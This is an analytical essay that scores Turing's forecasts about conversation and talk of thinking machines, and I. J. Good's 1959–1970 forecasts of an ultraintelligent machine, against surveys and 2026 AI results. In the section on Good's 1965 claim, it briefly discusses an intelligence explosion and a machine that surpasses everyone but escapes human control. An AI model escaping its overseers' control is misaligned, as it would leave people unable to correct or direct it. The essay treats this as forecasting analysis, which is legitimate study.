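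A shortage of ideas probably does not explain the whole delay. Researchers in 2000 did not know how to design and train a model like LLaMa, which is based on a network design from 2017. But even if they had been given the complete method in January 2000, along with a trick that cut the computation to a thousandth, ASCI White would have needed about 250 years to train the model, working on nothing else. Someone might have found a method that needed far less computation, since people learn to talk from far fewer words, but nobody has found one yet.

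The two explanations also overlap. Researchers learned how well very large models converse by building them, which they could not do until computing was cheap enough. With faster computers, they would probably have reached the ideas sooner, but if they had had better ideas in 1990, they would still have had to wait for the hardware.

Money and effort also mattered. Turing assumed that people would work steadily on the problem for fifty years, but for most of that time few researchers were interested in winning his imitation game. Still, a lack of effort can't explain a gap of 250,000 years of computing.

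In 1950 Turing believed that computers were probably fast enough already, but by the 1952 discussion he no longer did. This change may also help to explain the later date he gave there for the unrestricted test, 2052 or after, although he did not connect the two.

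## Checking Turing's forecast about how people would speak of machines

In the same paragraph as his five-minute forecast, Turing wrote that he believed "the use of words and general educated opinion" would change so much by the end of the century that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". The deadline is again 31 December 2000. Unlike the five-minute forecast, this one has no percentage, and Turing did not say that it depended on the other.

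### Forecasting talk about a meaningless question

Between the two forecasts, Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He could still forecast how people would talk, because anyone can observe habits of speech, even when what people say has no clear meaning. The word "computer" is an example of how such habits change. Turing explained digital computers by comparing them with a "human computer", a person who calculates by following rules, but fifty years later hardly anyone would have called a person a computer.

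A poll is the right way to check Turing's forecast because the forecast is about usage and opinion. This is consistent with his remark that it would be absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, since he refused to treat the way people use a word as the answer to that question.

Turing's paper also suggests why he expected opinion to change. He thought people doubted that machines could think because the thousands they had seen were ugly, narrow in purpose and useless for anything else. People who had seen better machines would presumably draw a different conclusion. He also pointed out that people credit one another with thought by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". In effect, he forecast that they would extend this convention to machines.

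The words "educated opinion" made the forecast harder to fulfil. Turing suspected that intellectual people were especially attached to the idea of human superiority, because they value thinking more than others do and tend to see it as what makes humans superior.

Turing also distinguished thinking from consciousness. He accepted that there was some mystery about consciousness but did not believe anyone had to solve it before answering his question. A person can consistently believe that a chess program thinks about its next move but feels nothing. Polls about whether machines are conscious are therefore only indirect evidence about this forecast.

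### What would count as meeting the forecast

Turing can't have meant only that people would use the word as a figure of speech, as when someone says that a slow computer is "still thinking". In his paper he mentions the current interest in "thinking machines", in quotation marks, so the figure of speech already existed in 1950.

On a stricter reading, the forecast is met only if educated people say that machines think and mean it literally. Turing did not say what share of them must do so, but "general" opinion must mean at least a majority.

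His actual words are about contradiction, which is harder to measure. A speaker may avoid contradiction because listeners agree, or because they no longer think the point worth arguing. The size of the audience matters too. If a share c of educated people would object, and n of them are listening, the chance that at least one objects is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Someone who speaks of machines thinking to one listener should expect contradiction only if more than half of educated people would object. With five listeners, if 13 per cent of educated people would object, at least one objection is more likely than not. So a majority of believers is not nearly enough for Turing's forecast to hold in a group if the rest are willing to speak up.

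### Around 2000

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Within days The New York Times published an article by the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott headlined "Yes, Computers Can Think". The "Yes" makes sense only if the headline's writer expected many readers to answer no.

The American philosopher John Searle was one of those who said no. In his best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. His answers look fluent, but he doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises Searle's conclusion that computers use rules to manipulate strings of symbols but don't understand what the symbols mean. He applied the same argument to Deep Blue in The New York Review of Books in 1999, while reviewing a book by Ray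 Kurzweil, who later made the bet with Kapor.

Ordinary users seem to have been no more willing to attribute minds to computers. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2024) cites experiments from the 1990s in which people responded to computers socially without believing that the machines had minds.

The forecast therefore failed at its deadline. Anyone who seriously told educated readers in 2000 that machines think should have expected an argument. Two articles and some laboratory studies don't measure general opinion, so they can't show how many people would have objected. But the programs of the day gave people little reason to change their minds, since judges at Dartmouth had recognised them as machines about nine times in ten.

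### What Americans say about thinking

Anthis and colleagues asked American adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much AI systems have various abilities. "Thinking analytically" averaged 62.7 among 1,232 people in 2021 and 67.1 among 1,169 people in 2023. Language models scored lower, at 57.7. "Having feelings" averaged 33.7 and then 36.5, so people separate thinking from feeling much as Turing did. An average of 67 doesn't mean that 67 per cent of people would say machines think. The word "analytically" may also have raised the scores, since it suggests work people have long trusted computers to do.

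The most direct evidence comes from *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), by the American research centre Imagining the Digital Future. In January 2025 the centre surveyed 500 adults who used language models. It asked them about the model they used most, with the question "do you feel that it acts like it…" followed by a list of abilities. For "shows the capacity to think and reason", 69 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said not at all and 13 per cent did not know.

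That is a clear majority, but only 39 per cent said that the model acted this way much or some of the time. The others who said yes chose "at least a small amount of the time". "Acts like" is also weaker than "does", because someone who thinks the performance is a sham could honestly say yes. On the other hand, 49 per cent considered the models smarter than themselves, which would be odd to say of something that doesn't think at all.

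The table compares these answers with answers about intentions and sentience, meaning the capacity to have feelings. All figures are percentages.

| Question | Who answered | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model act as if it can think and reason? | 500 US users of language models, January 2025 | 69 | 18 | 13 |
| Does it act as if it understands you? | The same 500 | 70 | 19 | 11 |
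| Does your main AI assistant have intentions? | 353 US adults, September 2025 | 37 | 47 | 16 |
| Do sentient AIs exist now? | 1,099 US adults, late 2024 | 17 | 45 | 38 |
| Do sentient AIs exist now? | 1,510 US adults on Prolific, late 2024 | 11 | 64 | 25 |

The row on intentions comes from Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*. The 353 respondents were apparently all people who use AI for emotional support, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else, though the polling company presents it as the view of Americans.

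The last two rows come from Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The first sample closely matched the American population. The people recruited through Prolific had more education and more experience with AI, and were much surer that no sentient AI exists. Pauketat and colleagues also compared the samples on broader measures, such as how much mind people see in AI, and found that differences in background generally explained little of the gap. The rows are therefore weak evidence for Turing's suspicion that educated opinion is more sceptical.

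### Consciousness, and what people mean by it

Headlines have reported far higher figures for consciousness. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, subtitled "Most people say yes", reports that two-thirds of those surveyed thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the figure as 67 per cent of 300 US residents.

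The difference between 67 and 17 per cent comes largely from wording. ArnoldIT's *Survey Finds Two Thirds of us Believe Chatbots Are Conscious* (2024) records that the Waterloo participants gave ratings from 1 to 100, and a person who thinks consciousness very unlikely can still choose a number above the minimum. Pauketat and colleagues offered only yes, no and not sure.

The more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Familiarity may therefore be changing opinion in the way Turing expected, or people who already think highly of ChatGPT may use it more.

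It is also unclear whether such answers are sincere. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes genuine beliefs from verbal endorsements and points out that nobody has systematically investigated which of the two people are expressing. The same doubt applies to polls about whether machines think, because a respondent who answers "yes" might, if challenged, say they only meant it loosely.

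People quickly object when a speaker is clearly sincere in attributing a mind to a machine. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the next month. His claim was about feeling, though, and a claim that LaMDA was thinking would probably have met less opposition.

### What philosophers say

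Philosophers are the educated people most likely to contradict a loose remark about thinking. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One question, as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67 per cent said it doesn't understand and 18 per cent said it does.

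The philosophers were also asked which kinds of beings are conscious. Ninety-five per cent included adult humans, 3 per cent current AI systems and 39 per cent future AI systems. Before the results came out, Pablo (2019) had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, to predict the figure for future AI systems. The 59 who answered expected about 53 per cent, so they too overestimated how far educated opinion had moved.

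None of this directly measures opinion about thinking. The Chinese room question is about understanding in an imaginary case, and a philosopher may believe that Searle's room understands nothing but that a differently designed machine would understand. The answers date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Bourget and Chalmers also ran a survey in 2009, but its 30 questions did not include the Chinese room, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

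Experts have not agreed on consciousness since then. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues in a 2026 draft of his book *AI and Consciousness* that experts don't know whether AI systems are or will be conscious. *Behaviourism's Revenge*, from Closer To Truth, predicts that the public will come to call AI conscious, without irony, before theory can support it.

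### "Thinking" as a feature

Use of the word "thinking" has changed faster than opinion. When OpenAI announced its o1 models in September 2024, it said it had trained them to spend more time thinking before they responded. Google named a model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking that December, and two months later Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a mode called "extended thinking". All three companies used the word for much the same procedure, in which the model writes out its working before answering and may try a method, notice a mistake and start again. Software developers can limit how much of this text a model produces. They pay for it by the token (a word or piece of a word), and it now appears on price lists as "thinking".

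Researchers use the word "think" just as freely. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), the experimenters asked a model to what extent chatbots have minds of their own and told it to "think step-by-step" before giving a number from 0 to 10. They assumed that the model could think, in some sense, even though they left open whether it has a mind.

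Some specialists object to this usage. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, who also disputed the claims for Eugene Goostman, warned that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see more in these systems than is there. In a 2025 paper whose title begins *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues argued that the text a model writes before its answer may look like human reasoning without serving the same function. They pointed to models that learned to give right answers from examples with incorrect reasoning steps.

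Apple researchers made a different complaint in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They found that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi passed a certain size. Critics replied that some of the puzzles required longer answers than the models could write and that others had no solution. This dispute was about how well the models of early 2025 reasoned, and later models may reason better. Shanahan's and Kambhampati's objections would still apply to a model that solved every puzzle.

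### How far the forecast has come true

Turing's forecast has come about half true, at least a quarter of a century late. Since about 2024, it has been normal to say at work that "the model thought for two minutes", and few colleagues would object. This fulfils the part of the forecast about the use of words, at least in English and among people who work with AI systems.

The part about opinion remains unfulfilled on the available evidence. A speaker who says that machines literally think should still expect someone to disagree. If the 18 per cent of American users who saw no sign of thinking all objected, a random audience of five users would include at least one objector 63 per cent of the time. Some would keep quiet, but philosophers would probably object more.

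The evidence is weakest on the most specific parts of the forecast. The surveys cover only Americans, and the best question about thinking was asked almost two years ago, of people who use language models rather than educated people in general. Pollsters could test the forecast much better by asking graduates in several countries whether machines think, and then whether they would correct somebody who said so.

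## How to turn Good's forecasts into something that can be checked

Good forecast when a machine would equal and then far outdo the best human minds, rather than how well a machine would converse or how people would speak of machines. He dated this at least four times between 1958 and 1970, but he named a different event each time, so each forecast needs its own scoring rule.

### Four dates in twelve years

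The earliest forecast comes from a lecture Good gave at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company printed in June 1959. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop, if anyone managed it within the next hundred years. He thought it "odds on", meaning more likely than not, that someone would. His range of 13 years and four months to 30 years, counted from June 1959, runs from late 1972 to the middle of 1989, and the hundred years end in June 2059.

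Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gives a single year, 1978. The essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts of AI for the funder Open Philanthropy. That is about $500 million, with a range of roughly $50 million to $5 billion. The year 1978 is twenty years after the IBM lecture, so Good had probably kept his earlier guess and dropped the margin.

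Good finished the first draft of the 1965 paper in April 1963. In it he gave only a deadline, the end of the century, but he seems to have already abandoned 1978. He expected that by about 1980 people working very closely with machines would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development. If those grants were still to come in 1980, the machine would hardly have existed in 1978.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good forecast when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. Muehlhauser quotes the date as "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. The last four years of that range fall after the end of 2000, the deadline in Good's 1965 forecast, but the two forecasts are compatible. If Good meant that the date had a two-in-three chance of falling within his range, and his uncertainty followed a bell curve, he gave the machine about a 74 per cent chance of arriving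 by that deadline.

| Published | Event | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989, if by 2059 | "Odds on" for 2059, none for the range |
| 1962 | A machine at Newton's level or better, followed by explosive progress in science | 1978 | A guess |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine that is the last invention people need to make | By the end of 2000 | More than 50 per cent |
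| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | None given |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later. Part of the shift may be because he was forecasting a different event, since an ultraintelligent machine is more demanding than a baby Newton, but he described both as the start of an explosion.

### The condition in the 1959 guess

Good's range for the artificial brain applies only if somebody builds one by 2059. If nobody does, the range is neither right nor wrong. But if 1989 passes without such a machine, at least one part of the forecast must fail. Either someone builds it between 1989 and 2059, and the range was wrong, or nobody does, and an event that Good called more likely than not failed to happen.

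The condition also makes the forecast less confident than it looks. Let q be the chance Good gave to success within a hundred years, and c the share of that chance that he placed before the end of his range. His overall chance of success by 1989 was then

q × c

If q was 60 per cent and c was five-sixths, their product is 50 per cent, so Good may have thought there was no better than an even chance that anyone would have an artificial brain by 1989.

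Good's phrase "really useful" is unclear. On a plain reading, a machine that did a wide range of mental work for paying customers would qualify. But Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", at which a machine costing perhaps $100 million could design a better one. He concluded that very good machines would follow soon after the first useful one, so he expected the useful brain and the start of the explosion to come close together.

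### From a lizard to Newton

Good argues most fully for a date in the 1962 essay, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal that cannot play draughts at all. He reasoned that a lizard is held back by its small brain, so engineers could get from there to a baby's level by spending many times as much, and to the baby Newton and beyond by spending a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, after which science would develop explosively.

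In this argument, only the lizard-level machine requires a discovery. Engineers then need only money to reach the level of a baby and then of Newton, and after that the machine does the designing. The date therefore depends almost entirely on how long the lizard-level machine takes to build, and Good gives no reason in the passage to expect that to take less than sixteen years rather than fifty.

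The argument from evolution also supports a weaker conclusion than Good drew from it. Animals have existed for roughly 600 million years, and small lizard-like reptiles for a little over 300 million. A million years in human form is a tiny part of either period, which fits his view that the last step is small. But evolution took about as long to get from something like a lizard to a human baby as from the first animals to the lizard. If time measures difficulty, getting from the lizard to the baby is about half the problem. Time may not measure difficulty at all. Good had called evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" in the IBM lecture and argued that people could select designs more intelligently.

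A machine would also need time to learn. Newton did his first great work in mathematics and physics at 22 or 23, so a machine that learned at a human pace would have had to start in the mid-1950s to be ready by 1978. Good must have assumed that machines would learn much faster than children. One reason he gave in 1965 was that a machine fluent in ordinary language could be taught rapidly.

### What the machine would cost

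Good's cost estimates vary because he was pricing different things. His figures of $100 million in 1959 and $500 million in 1962 were for a machine good enough to start an intelligence explosion. In 1965 he estimated the cost of imitating a whole brain cell by cell. He assumed ten billion nerve cells at ten dollars for each artificial one, which gives $100 billion. Muehlhauser notes that the brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, so the same method would give $860 billion.

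Good doubted that anyone would pay that much. He measured value in "keynes", a unit based on an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He thought that no more than about a thousandth of a keynes was likely to be available, which was £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. That is well within his 1962 range. He valued the machine at perhaps a million keynes, which would justify the spending even if the chance of success were one in a billion. But he added that the value could be positive or negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant.

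The fairest reading of the 1962 figure is that it covers all spending on the project up to the first working machine, in 1962 dollars. American prices have risen about elevenfold since then, so the range is roughly $550 million to $55 billion in today's dollars.

### What counts as ultraintelligent

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is very strict. Because of the word "all", a machine fails if the best human still beats it at even one intellectual activity. It has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best poet at poetry, because the comparison is with "any man however clever", and the word "far" means it has to win by a wide margin.

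Good's other remarks in the paper help to settle doubtful cases. He expected the machine to translate languages and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry at high speed, so his definition covers more than calculation. He also described a stage before ultraintelligence in which people and machines working closely together would achieve the best intellectual results, with the machine contributing speed and accuracy and the person contributing imagination. This suggests that if the best person in a field can still improve the machine's work, the machine has not far surpassed that person.

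A chess program might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, but Good did not think such a win would mean much. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, so that memorised openings would be useless. A scorer should likewise test a machine on problems it cannot have seen before.

### The step to an intelligence explosion

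Good's argument for an intelligence explosion rests on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. It also needs an assumption he left unstated, that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If they did, the machine can design something better than the best that people can design, and so better than itself. Its successor will be a better designer still and can repeat the process.

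Good's idea had predecessors. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who suggested in 1949 that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, but that above it the process could become "explosive". It also quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing said he thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers".

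Good compared the machine with individuals, but thousands of people work together to design a modern computer. A machine could therefore be a better designer than any one of them and still be worse than the whole industry. Its owners could run many copies to do the work of an industry, but they might not be able to afford enough of them at first, so the intelligence explosion might start some time after the first machine is built.

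The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. His answer depends on this guess, for which he gave no argument. Twice the money might buy only a second machine of ordinary ability, and two ordinary minds do not equal Newton's. Three years earlier he had thought that a small percentage more would be enough to go beyond Newton.

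The most serious objection is that each improvement may be smaller than the one before. Suppose people build a machine with ability 1. It designs a successor that is better by an amount g, and after that each gain is r times the previous one. If r is less than 1, the total ability after any number of generations stays below

1 + g + gr + gr² + … = 1 + g / (1 − r)

If g is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the limit is 1.2. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good argued, but none is more than 20 per cent better than the first. If r is 0.9, the limit is 2. There is no limit only if r is 1 or more, and Good's premises do not determine r.

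Defenders of the argument can reply that an explosion does not have to continue forever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, which could happen even if there is a limit, provided the limit is high enough. It may be high, because a machine can be larger than a skull and Good expected its parts to be about a million times faster than nerve cells. This makes an explosion plausible but does not show how quickly it would happen, since a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person must still wait for factories to make its successor's parts. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong.

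### Where the date came from

Good wrote at such length about the brain in 1965 because he believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". His IBM lecture had been about the perceptron, a network of simple units designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, which learned to sort shapes when a trainer strengthened the connections that led to right answers. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat quotes Good as later recalling that he had thought neural networks as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine, but in 1965 Good had considered them more likely.

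Good adopted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a word or simple thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of nerve cells spread through the brain's outer layer. These cells keep one another active for up to about half a second while suppressing the rest, so a ten-second sentence would take about twenty assemblies. Good added the idea of subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for about ten seconds after their assembly breaks up and help decide which assembly comes next.

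He illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of π. The same digit is followed by different digits at different places in π, so the reciter cannot work out the next digit from the last one alone. But if traces of the last six digits are still active, 4-1-5-9-2-6 is enough to bring up the 5.

On this theory, the meaning of a statement lies in the subassemblies that it leaves active, and two statements mean nearly the same thing if they leave similar ones. Good also proposed a formula. For each assembly A that might come next, the meaning of a statement S is given by

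log [ P(A | told that S is true) / P(A | told that S is false) ]

with the person's previous thoughts and frame of mind held the same in both cases. This is the weight of evidence that Hut 8 had measured in decibans. The next thought is the evidence, and the hypothesis is that somebody told the person S.

Good thought that brains store meanings because this takes fewer links. If each idea could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that linked wordings would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links to do the work of one link between two ideas. He thought a machine would need to save links in the same way, but that its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning, because a large enough network could learn meaning through reward and punishment, much as a child does.

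None of this produces a date, because engineers who accepted the theory would know what to imitate but not how long the work would take. Good offered no blueprint, and he called his conclusions primarily his own opinions.

His remarks about hardware come closer to a timetable. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, a million times the rate of a nerve cell. In 1958 he had thought electronic parts might have that advantage within ten years. He also guessed that only a machine with millions of units working at once could match the brain's recall, and suggested connecting them with tiny radio transmitters. If fast parts and large grants arrived around 1980, engineers would have twenty years to build the machine before the deadline. That would be reasonable if the method were already known, but the project Good described still needed its main discovery.

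### Two claims in one sentence

Good's 1965 forecast combines two claims, both of which he placed "within the twentieth century". One is that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine, which can be called A. The other is that it will be the last invention that people need to make, which can be called B. The probability that both are true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

which cannot be greater than the probability of either. If Good thought the whole sentence more probable than not, he must have thought the same of A alone, and probably by a larger margin. For example, if he believed that B had an 80 per cent chance of being true once the machine existed, he must have given A more than 62.5 per cent.

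It is hard to tell how likely Good thought B was. He expected the explosion to follow without question, which suggests a probability near 100 per cent. But earlier in the paper he made the same claim on the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Barrat notes that people who quote the passage nearly always omit this condition. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant of many years, also told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

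Because of the condition, a machine that surpassed everyone but escaped human control would fulfil A and not B. So would a machine that needed human inventors to fill gaps in its abilities. If nobody built the machine by the end of 2000, the whole sentence fails and the scorer can ignore B.

### Rules for resolving the forecasts

The hardest word to turn into a rule is "all", because no list of tests can cover every intellectual activity. A scorer can instead let sceptics choose the tests. For a fixed period, say a year, anyone may name an intellectual activity and the person who is best at it. The machine and that person then tackle new problems, and independent judges compare the results without knowing which is which. The machine qualifies if it does better at least nine times out of ten in every activity named. Nine in ten is arbitrary, but "far surpass" must mean well above half. The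 machine must work without human help, and only public evidence counts, because nobody can score a machine that is kept secret.

The challenge rule is harsh because a machine could be better than everyone at science and engineering and still fail by losing at writing limericks, which would not delay an intelligence explosion. The result under a more lenient rule is therefore worth recording too. This rule tests only machine design, the activity that Good's argument depends on. A machine meets it by designing, without human designers, a better machine than the best human teams can.

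| Forecast | It comes true if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1959, plain reading | A machine learns a wide range of mental jobs that it was not specially built for, and people regularly pay for its work | Between late 1972 and mid-1989, with June 2059 as the outer limit |
| 1959, critical size | A machine meets the lenient rule | The same |
| 1962, date | A machine does science at least as well as the leading scientists, and discoveries then come much faster than before | 1978, or 1973 to 1986 with a margin |
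| 1962, cost | The project that first achieves this has spent $50 million to $5 billion in 1962 dollars | When it happens |
| 1965 | A machine meets the challenge rule, stays under human control and leaves no field in which people still need to invent | 31 December 2000 |
| 1965, computer speed | A large working computer reaches a billion pulses a second | 31 December 1980 |
| 1970 | A machine meets the challenge rule | Between 1984 and the end of 2004 |

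The margin for 1978 comes from the IBM lecture, whose factor of one and a half is applied here to the sixteen years between 1962 and 1978. Without it, the forecast would fail if the machine arrived in 1979, which is too strict a test for something Good called a guess. A forecast also fails if the machine arrives before the start of the forecast's range, because Good would have been too pessimistic.

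Good gave no separate date for his forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would need to work in parallel and would probably use a very large artificial neural network. The forecast can be checked only once such a machine exists, by looking at how it was built.

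## Checking Good's forecasts in 2000 and in 2026

The deadline Good set in 1965 passed on 31 December 2000 without an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had come near building one. The best programs of the time each did one difficult task well and nothing else.

### The machines of 2000

IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was the most famous of them. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips designed only for chess, and grandmasters had helped prepare its openings. Shuffling the back row, as Good proposed, would have made those openings useless, but Deep Blue might still have won, because most of its strength came from the search. It could not have played draughts or explained its moves.

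The program EQP did something closer to what Good had in mind. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote it to search for proofs, and in October 1996 it proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. But McCune chose the problem, and EQP could handle only statements in a narrow logical form. At Go, strong amateurs could beat the best programs even after giving them a head start of more than twenty stones.

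The machine Good forecast did not exist in 2000 by either rule. Under the challenge rule, where sceptics name the activities, every machine would have failed on Go alone. Under the lenient rule, which tests only the design of machines, every machine would also have failed, because no computer could design a better computer without engineers. Engineers did use software to lay out chip wiring. An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists Good's sentence as falsified in 2000.

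His forecast of a billion pulses a second by about 1980 failed too. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Computers that ran at a billion pulses a second went on sale in 2000.

### Any man however clever

Good's forecast is much harder to judge for late 2026. His machine has to beat the cleverest person in each field, and machines now come closest to doing so in mathematics.

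Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. In July 2025 the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. Between the two results, Epoch had corrected the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, but those changes can't account for such a large rise.

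No single mathematician could match that score, because the problems come from many specialities. But each problem's author already knew the answer, so the test cannot show that a machine surpasses the best person in each speciality, and open problems are a better test of that.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as possible. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

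The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar one. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, which ran to 17 million lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), within a week Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff had used Claude to cut it to about 76,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had checked the short version without finding an error.

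The best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, so the proof is strong evidence that a machine can contribute what no person had managed, but weaker evidence that a machine could have done it alone. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof depends on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

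Good expected a partnership between person and machine to come before ultraintelligence, with the person supplying the imagination. According to Alpöge, an employee of the company that sells Claude, the machine supplied some of the imagination too, but a person still chose the direction. Outsiders have checked the proof, but nobody has checked the account of who did what. The proof would not count as a win under the challenge rule, which requires the machine to work without help.

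Writing mathematics that other people can follow is also an intellectual activity, and the machine did it poorly. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, has written a 265-page account of the ideas, which is still incomplete.

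OpenAI's claim of September 2026 would fit Good's definition better, since the company credits the work to its agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It announced that they had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in which an outside force acts on the fluid. This account of how the work was done is the company's own.

### Far surpass

Good's word "far" requires a wide margin over people, and some of the best-known tests can't measure one. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent.

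On 3 September 2026 the Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that sends the game to a model and returns its moves. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

Good's definition allows a developer to supply such software, just as Turing's forecast allows a persona prompt. The 99.9 per cent figure is therefore a fair measure of what the machine could do, while the 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing one company's model with another's. But a machine that solves every game has only matched people, so the test can show that a machine falls short of Good's standard but not that it meets it.

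Another way to measure a margin is by the length of the work. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

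A machine that succeeds half the time at sixteen hours of work, or two working days, does not far surpass a person who succeeds nearly every time. Later models can probably do better, but METR cannot yet say by how much. The work that made people call Newton clever took him months or years, and no existing test has tasks that long.

### All the intellectual activities

One clear failure is enough to exclude a machine from Good's definition, and current systems still have several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, describes systems that can solve advanced problems in mathematics and science but make basic errors in multi-step projects and make false statements. That assessment predates the models released in the autumn, which may make fewer such errors.

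People who think superintelligence is close concede that models do not yet surpass humans in every field, as Good's definition requires. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it "is arriving". But according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he also listed what still keeps models from greatly surpassing humanity in every field: know-how in particular subjects, "plumbing", and experimentation. He argued that none of these is a shortage of intelligence, but the reason doesn't matter for Good's definition. A machine that lacks the know-how to beat the best surgeon at planning an operation has not surpassed her at that task.

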